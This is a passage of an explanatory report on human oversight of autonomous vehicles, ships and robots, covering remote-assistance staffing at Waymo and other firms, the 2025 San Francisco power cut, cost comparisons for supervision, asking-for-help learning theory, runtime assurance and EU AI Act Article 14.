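Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time directly, by giving robots random goals and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. The results were consistently too high, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and often didn't trust it to solve small problems by itself. A manufacturer that times its machines without a supervisor present may overestimate fan-out for the same reason.

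The formula can also be too pessimistic. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from people controlling one robot at a time to predict how quickly they would finish a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones some teams finished much faster than predicted. Their supervisors had spread the robots out, ignored most of them, and guided whichever one was nearest when a target appeared. This worked because any robot could do any other's job. A robotaxi company can't use the same strategy, because each car with a passenger has to complete its own trip.

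Both groups needed to describe how hard a maze was. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich combined the number of junctions with the amount of clutter, estimated from the robot's own sensors and movements. Two of their mazes scored 0.373 and 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two researchers admit that the score is somewhat subjective and, like other complexity scales, depends on the task and the robot.

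### When almost nothing happens

A very reliable machine has a very long neglect time. If it needs 30 seconds of help every ten hours, the formula gives a fan-out of 1,201, but a person assigned to watch just one such machine would have almost nothing to do all day. People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

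In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver killed near Williston in 2016 had also stopped paying attention to a system that usually worked. Both were supervising only one car, so giving each person fewer machines would not have helped.

One solution is for people to respond when a machine requests help instead of watching it. A person who answers a question every minute has more reason to stay alert than one who watches for a rare mistake. But the machine must then detect that it needs help, which Waymo's cars failed to do at several closed freeway lanes.

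### Remote help at seven companies

Most robotaxi companies work this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for about 43 cars, although some would have been parked or charging. The assistants don't monitor particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system routes it to a free assistant with the right training, who usually deals with it in seconds and returns to the pool.

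The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it can get around an obstacle. The car does not have to follow the advice. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, while a US team handles collisions and contact with the police. That team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never done so outside training.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Waymo and six other companies in February 2026 to ask how they used remote staff, and their answers differed in several ways.

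- Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, does not let its staff drive remotely. They work 12-hour shifts with breaks.
- May Mobility also limits staff to suggesting or approving manoeuvres, and gives them a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.
- Tesla lets staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.
- Zoox tracks how busy its staff are, and can bring in more people or reduce the number of available robotaxis.
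- Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This is a share, so it doesn't show whether the total fell.
- Nuro says its software overrides any remote input that could create a safety risk.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says none of the seven companies would disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. May Mobility argued that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies, but a regulator could set a common definition. Without the number of requests, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has enough staff.

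Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation. His office also criticises Waymo for using overseas staff without US driving licences, and for a longer signal delay to the Philippines (250 milliseconds instead of 150). The lack of licences is a reasonable concern, since staff judge situations on American roads. The extra tenth of a second seems less important for advice that takes several seconds, although it would matter for remote driving.

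### How many requests can 70 people answer?

The missing figure makes a large difference. The calculation below uses Waymo's figures for fleet size and number of staff, but assumed values for the time per request and the request rates. It also treats all 3,000 cars as active and every assistant as able to answer every question.

If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the fleet needs 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds of help an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so this keeps 25 people fully occupied. If each car sends a request every five minutes, the fleet needs 300 people. Seventy people can answer 70 × 3,600 / 30 = 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car.

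A large pool of staff works well below that limit because cars usually need help at different times. Above it, delays grow quickly. If the rate rises to 3.5 requests per car per hour, staff receive 10,500 requests an hour but can answer only 8,400. After one hour, the backlog is 2,100 requests, and a new request waits 15 minutes.

The limit also falls as the fleet grows. A later Waymo recall covered 4,488 cars, and with 70 assistants, each car could send only about 1.9 requests an hour. Waymo says that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, so it may not need to hire in proportion to its fleet. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. A request rate measured in familiar cities may therefore underestimate the rate in a new one.

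### The San Francisco power cut

A far more sudden change came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. When a traffic light is out, the cars sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that they can go.

For the first few hours, Waymo saw no notable problems at dark signals. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stuck at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

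By then the cars were already in the way of emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same commission, describes three cases. Early in the afternoon, firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic at the substation where the power cut began. A stopped car later delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who had called Waymo at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about that car at 5:46 pm.

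Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline that afternoon and evening, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it spent on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and in seven of them a Waymo car blocked public transport. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers but while its cars were still on the street.

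Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which SFMTA puts at up to 64. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFMTA accepts that its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

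The number of dark signals doesn't explain the backlog by itself. Even if each of the roughly 7,000 crossings that day had needed a 30-second answer, 70 people could have answered them all in 50 minutes. So the requests probably came in bursts, took longer than 30 seconds to answer, or needed training that only some assistants had. Fewer assistants may also have been on duty that Saturday than in February.

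Another possibility is that the company managed the queue of requests badly. The law scholar Smith has seen companies in this industry do so when they get more requests than staff can answer, and speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this happened here. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car as a separate case wouldn't account for this. The fan-out formula has the same weakness, because it assumes that one machine's trouble doesn't cause another's.

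### Letting the cars ask less

Waymo responded partly by reducing the number of questions. It can now mark an area as having no power, which lets cars there proceed through dark traffic lights, in Waymo's words, "more decisively". It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about broken signals. The company said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had far fewer cars.

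The change can be seen as removing a check that had started to do harm. On an ordinary day, a traffic light that looks dark may be a working one hidden by glare or a lorry, so it makes sense to check with a person. During a power cut, the light is almost certainly off, and one person can confirm that once for the whole area instead of answering the same question at every junction. If most of the requests were needless, they took up time that staff needed for real problems, as a detector's false alarms do.

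Waymo's decision that its cars needed less help during a power cut can also be seen as a response to running out of people to provide it. Junctions are harder during a power cut because drivers are confused, pedestrians are unlit and police direct traffic by hand. Waymo also saves money when its cars ask fewer questions. Power returns street by street, so if Waymo is slow to update the area it has marked as without power, a car could mistake a hidden red light for one that is switched off.

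Waymo's accounts of the power cut don't include what would be the most useful evidence, which is how often assistants told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If they almost never did, the confirmations wasted time. If they did so even once in 500 requests, they may have prevented 14 mistakes over the 7,000 crossings.

For dark traffic lights alone, the favourable reading seems stronger, because the cars get information they didn't have before. But that information doesn't ensure that someone answers the emergency hotline. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge in requests had also delayed its hotline. California later required companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, which addresses this problem more directly. Zoox reduces the number of available cars when staff are busy, which would also help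 if the company does it before the streets are blocked. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

More human involvement can also introduce mistakes. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

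The car had done the right thing until the assistant told it something false. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but this one didn't. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second would have barely changed the picture because both the car and the bus were standing still.

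The case doesn't show that the car would have done better alone. Waymo had recalled its cars a month earlier because they kept passing school buses, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that one did so again in Austin on 25 March. Human drivers made the same mistake in the original case, when five other vehicles passed the bus. Remote staff can also help. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica the same month, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

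Even a small error rate adds up across a fleet. If assistants got one answer in 1,000 wrong, a team handling 8,400 requests an hour would give about eight wrong answers an hour. Most would probably do no harm, because the car still checks for obstacles before it moves. But this check can't catch every mistake, since the road past a school bus may be clear until a child steps out.

Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes something that might be a school bus. The burden would be small, because a needless wait behind a bus is short and such questions are presumably rare. Two people looking at the same unclear video might still make the same mistake, so the second assistant should at least answer without seeing the first one's answer.

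## When should oversight vary, and when should it stay fixed?

Having a person check each vehicle that might be a school bus takes a few seconds, so it is easy to justify. Continuous live supervision costs far more, and whether it prevents enough harm to be worth the money depends on the setting.

### The price of watching

A company or regulator can compare the hourly cost of a supervisor with the harm that the supervisor would prevent. Live supervision is worth paying for when

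failure rate × harm per failure × share of failures caught > cost of supervision

Suppose a supervisor costs £60 an hour and catches 80 per cent of failures. The other figures in the table are invented too.

| | Open water | City |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 200 hours |
| Harm per failure | £50,000 | £200,000 |
| Expected harm per hour | £50 | £1,000 |
| Harm prevented per hour | £40 | £800 |

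In the city, supervision prevents harm worth about 13 times its cost. At sea, it costs £20 an hour more than the harm it prevents is worth, so the owner could spend the money better elsewhere.

A small share of mislabelled hours would reverse the result for the sea, though. If 6 per cent of the hours labelled "open water" carry city risk, because the ship meets a regatta or crosses a busy ferry route, the average saving is 0.94 × £40 + 0.06 × £800 = £86 an hour, and supervision saves more than it costs. It breaks even when 2.6 per cent of the hours are mislabelled, or about one in 38.

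Whether supervision is worthwhile also depends on its cost and on the mistakes supervisors make. If one person can watch two ships as well as one, the cost per ship falls to £30, and supervision pays even on truly open water. But a supervisor who misunderstands what a machine is doing may override it when it is behaving safely, as Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) warn in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. One such mistake every 5,000 hours, costing £50,000, would reduce the benefit of supervision by £10 an hour.

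Nobody knows the failure rate of a new system. After N hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. A cautious owner who used this upper limit would need 2,000 failure-free hours at sea, or 8,000 in the city, before dropping supervision.

The comparison also depends on whose losses count. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's engineers decide whether a risk is acceptable, while its occupants and other road users bear it. An operator that expected to pay for only 5 per cent of the harm would value supervision in the city at £40 an hour, so it would drop supervision there too. This is a good reason for a regulator to do the calculation, or for the law to make operators pay for more of the harm they cause.

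### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A system that asked for help only when it needed it would remove much of the burden of oversight. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can be safe. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks a mentor and follows the mentor's choice. Its goal is to get through every step without a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. This is much stricter than doing well on average, because small risks compound over many steps, as a software agent's errors do in a long task.

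The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions. It need not be perfect, but the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. The loss of safety from reusing it is at most L × the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.

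Without the last assumption, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrongly in about half of those, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. With L = 1, each wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

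If the mentor's policy is learnable, the agent can do far better. It favours policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, and occasionally asks at random to keep learning. It also asks when it is considering an action that the mentor has never recommended in a similar enough situation. The learning makes mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero as the number of steps grows.

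Requests become rarer because each answer also covers similar situations. Suppose that only wind speed matters to a ship, that the wind ranges from 0 to 40 knots, and that the right action is always the same. If the ship makes a request whenever the wind speed differs by more than 2 knots from that of every earlier request, it will make at most 20 requests, apart from the random checks, however long it sails. If it later meets winds of up to 60 knots, it will make about ten more.

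Real settings have many features besides wind, which makes the guarantee much weaker. With one feature, a thousandfold increase in the number of steps lowers the upper limit on the rate of asking by about two-thirds. With ten features, it lowers the limit by only about 15 per cent. Both figures leave out a logarithmic factor that weakens the guarantee further.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the situations they meet later, and which must both avoid disaster and do their job well. It compares the agent's performance with what the mentor would have achieved from the same start, so an agent that wrecks its ship in the first hour gets no credit for doing as well as possible afterwards. The threshold for asking gets stricter on longer missions, because they have more steps on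 which a mistake could be fatal. With one feature, the threshold is a distance of 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000.

The agent still has to judge which situations are similar in ways that matter for safety. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry much the same cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to treat them as different. Detectors of unfamiliar input aren't yet reliable enough to make this judgment, because they have many misses and false alarms. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. A ship can often wait for an answer, but a car in traffic usually can't.

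Even so, the theory supports starting with close oversight in a new setting and relaxing it as the system gains experience there. Experience in another setting should count only as far as the two settings are alike.

### By place, by monitor or both

A company could fix the level of oversight for each place in advance, or let a live monitor set it. It could also combine the two by letting the monitor raise the level but never lower it.

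Hodge and colleagues describe two traffic signs that show why a company might want both a rule based on place and a monitor. A Chinese sign is outside the declared domain of a car built for Europe, so the rule would keep the car away from it. A rare European sign is inside that domain, so the rule can't help if the car's software has seen too few examples to learn the sign, but a monitor might.

The cost comparison can give a rough idea of what each design is worth. Suppose a ship sails for 1,000 hours, 60 of which carry city risk, and the chart marks 30 of those 60 in advance. The monitor detects 80 per cent of the risky hours and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of the other hours. The table uses the earlier costs and assumes that a supervisor can start immediately.

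| Design | Hours supervised | Cost of supervision | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0 | £0 | £107,000 | £107,000 |
| Constant supervision | 1,000 | £60,000 | £21,400 | £81,400 |
| Fixed by place | 30 | £1,800 | £83,000 | £84,800 |
| Set by monitor | 142 | £8,520 | £64,840 | £73,360 |
| Mixed | 148 | £8,880 | £60,040 | £68,920 |

The mixed design costs least and is less affected by a poor monitor. If the monitor detects only 30 per cent of the risky hours, the total cost rises to about £95,600 with the monitor alone but only £80,000 with the mixed design, because the monitor can't cancel the supervision that the chart requires.

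A monitor that could lower oversight would save money when, for example, a ferry crossing is empty at night, but it could also leave a risky hour unsupervised. That loses £740, whereas supervising a safe hour wastes £20, so the company can supervise up to 37 safe hours for each risky hour it catches without losing money overall. People can still lower the level after looking at the evidence, as Waymo does when it marks an area as having no power so that its cars stop sending queries about every dark traffic light.

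A fixed level of oversight is easiest to inspect and staff. With a monitor, a whole fleet can send requests at once, as happened in San Francisco, and the supervisor may not be free. Combining a fixed level with a monitor has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the company at least knows the minimum number of people it needs.

Any monitor may also switch back and forth when the system is near the boundary of its domain. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its domain for a minimum time after each crossing, and favouring early detection.

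### A simple controller in reserve

Some failures happen too fast for any supervisor to react. Runtime assurance deals with them by pairing a complex controller, often one trained on examples, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave the region where that controller can still keep it safe.

Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot at 4 metres per second, and a monitor switches to a simple controller that brakes when an obstacle is too close. If the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. It travels another metre if checking and switching take a quarter of a second, so the monitor has to begin its check when the obstacle is at least 5 metres ahead. The engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the brakes, but they don't have to prove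 anything about the learned controller.

American F-16 fighters have used a similar system since 2014. If the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 9 metres to stop, so switching at 5 metres is too late. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle, and the simple controller needs a safe action to take. Braking works for the robot but not for a drone in mid-air.

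The backup therefore has to suit the setting. Hawkins and colleagues take the same approach to operation outside the declared domain. They suggest that an underwater vehicle that sinks too deep should rise. A car can't leave bad weather as easily, so it needs another plan. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands.

Runtime assurance can also change whether a supervisor is worth the money. If a backup stops half of all failures by itself, the value of the supervisor in the city falls from £800 to £400 an hour, which is still well above the cost. For hours labelled "open water", when 6 per cent of them carry city risk, the value falls from £86 to £43 an hour, and supervision then costs more than it saves.

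### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. According to the European Commission's text, a provider can build oversight measures into a high-risk system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or both. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. The article doesn't specify which settings need more oversight, how many people to employ or how fast they must respond.

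Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

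Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the vehicles in this report. The amended *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu puts motor vehicles, drones, marine equipment, railways and machinery in a separate section, where only a few other articles of the Act apply. The EU intends to apply the Act's requirements to these products through each industry's own rules. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components.

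Existing systems also get a grace period. A company that put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Because the grace period depends on the design, moving an unchanged system from an easy setting to a hard one would apparently not end it.

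It is also unclear how anyone will test whether oversight is good enough. The methods expected in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether supervisors catch 80 per cent of failures or 20 requires an experiment or a good operating record. The cost comparison depends heavily on that share.

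### What SACE asks for

SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is voluntary and much more specific about settings. It explains how to build a safety case for an autonomous system. The developer first defines what the system does by itself, what people remain responsible for, and the conditions in which the system will operate.

Those conditions need to be specific, but too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. For an office robot, "doors" is too broad a category, because a laser sensor may not detect a glass one. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the developer should list children and adults separately.

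The developer then has to argue that the system stays safe outside the declared conditions. This includes showing that it detects the boundary, crosses it safely and has a plan for what to do beyond it. Hawkins and colleagues ask for checks on approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each case, the system might react too early or too late, miss the boundary, detect one that isn't there, or keep its conclusion for too short or too long a time.

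A developer could use SACE to justify a fixed level of supervision, a variable one or a mix, because SACE doesn't assign a level to each kind of place. That flexibility suits guidance covering everything from office robots to ships, but it leaves the assessor to decide whether the developer's argument is convincing.

### Lenient categories and risky handovers

Varying oversight gives operators a reason to seek categories that require less of it. In the invented example, an operator that labels an hour in the city as open water saves £60, while other people lose £800 of protection. Companies can do this to some extent under the AI Act, because whether a component has a "safety function" depends on the purpose its provider declares. Under the 2026 amendment, functions intended solely for convenience or better performance don't count.

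The best reply is to classify systems by facts that the operator can't choose, as the European drone rules do with population density. Similarly, the AI Act also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its declared purpose. Inspectors can also check labels by sampling. If they examine about 115 randomly chosen "open water" hours and find none with city risk, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of mislabelled hours is below 2.6 per cent, the level at which supervision becomes worthwhile.

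Another objection is that variable oversight creates handovers, which are themselves dangerous. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over an automated vehicle. A car at 130 km/h travels nearly a kilometre in that time. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of around 35 seconds for a driver to steady the steering. They also describe a ship that navigates by itself only in wide channels. If the channel's width varies, the ship might keep control where it is too narrow, or return control to the crew in a wide stretch when they aren't ready.

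This objection is a good reason to change levels less often, but not to stop changing them. Suppose 1 takeover in 10,000 causes a £200,000 accident, so that each takeover costs £20 on average. Dropping supervision on open water saves £20 an hour, so it is worthwhile only if the quiet stretch lasts more than an hour. The ship with the varying channel should keep its crew in control until it has passed the last narrow stretch.

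### Boredom and responsibility

A constant level of supervision avoids handovers but gives supervisors long quiet periods, when their attention fades. If boredom halves the share of failures a supervisor catches at sea, supervision prevents only £20 of harm an hour. Even if 6 per cent of hours are as risky as those in a city, it prevents an average of £43 an hour, less than the £60 it costs.

Boredom is therefore a stronger argument against constantly watching every ship than against variable oversight. In quiet settings, an owner could spend more on testing, limits and runtime assurance, and call a person only when needed. Because people on call would get little practice, the owner should spend some of the savings on regular training, including for rare emergencies.

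Some people would reject the cost comparison altogether for certain decisions. They would say, for example, that a responsible person should decide whether to kill someone, wherever the decision is made and however few mistakes the machine makes. Similarly, the AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match whether the camera is in an empty corridor or a crowded station.

Supporters of variable oversight can accept such fixed duties and still let everything else vary. The international code for autonomous ships does something similar. It requires every ship to have a human master but allows different modes of operation on one voyage. However, exceptions can weaken a fixed duty, and the biometric rule makes exceptions for policing and border control, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

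A fixed duty can also leave a person responsible but without real control. Saghafian and colleagues warn that operators may remain answerable for the outcome even as they become less involved and understand less of what the system is doing. They argue that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene. A law that requires a responsible person should therefore also set a minimum time for the decision and limit how many other systems that person oversees.
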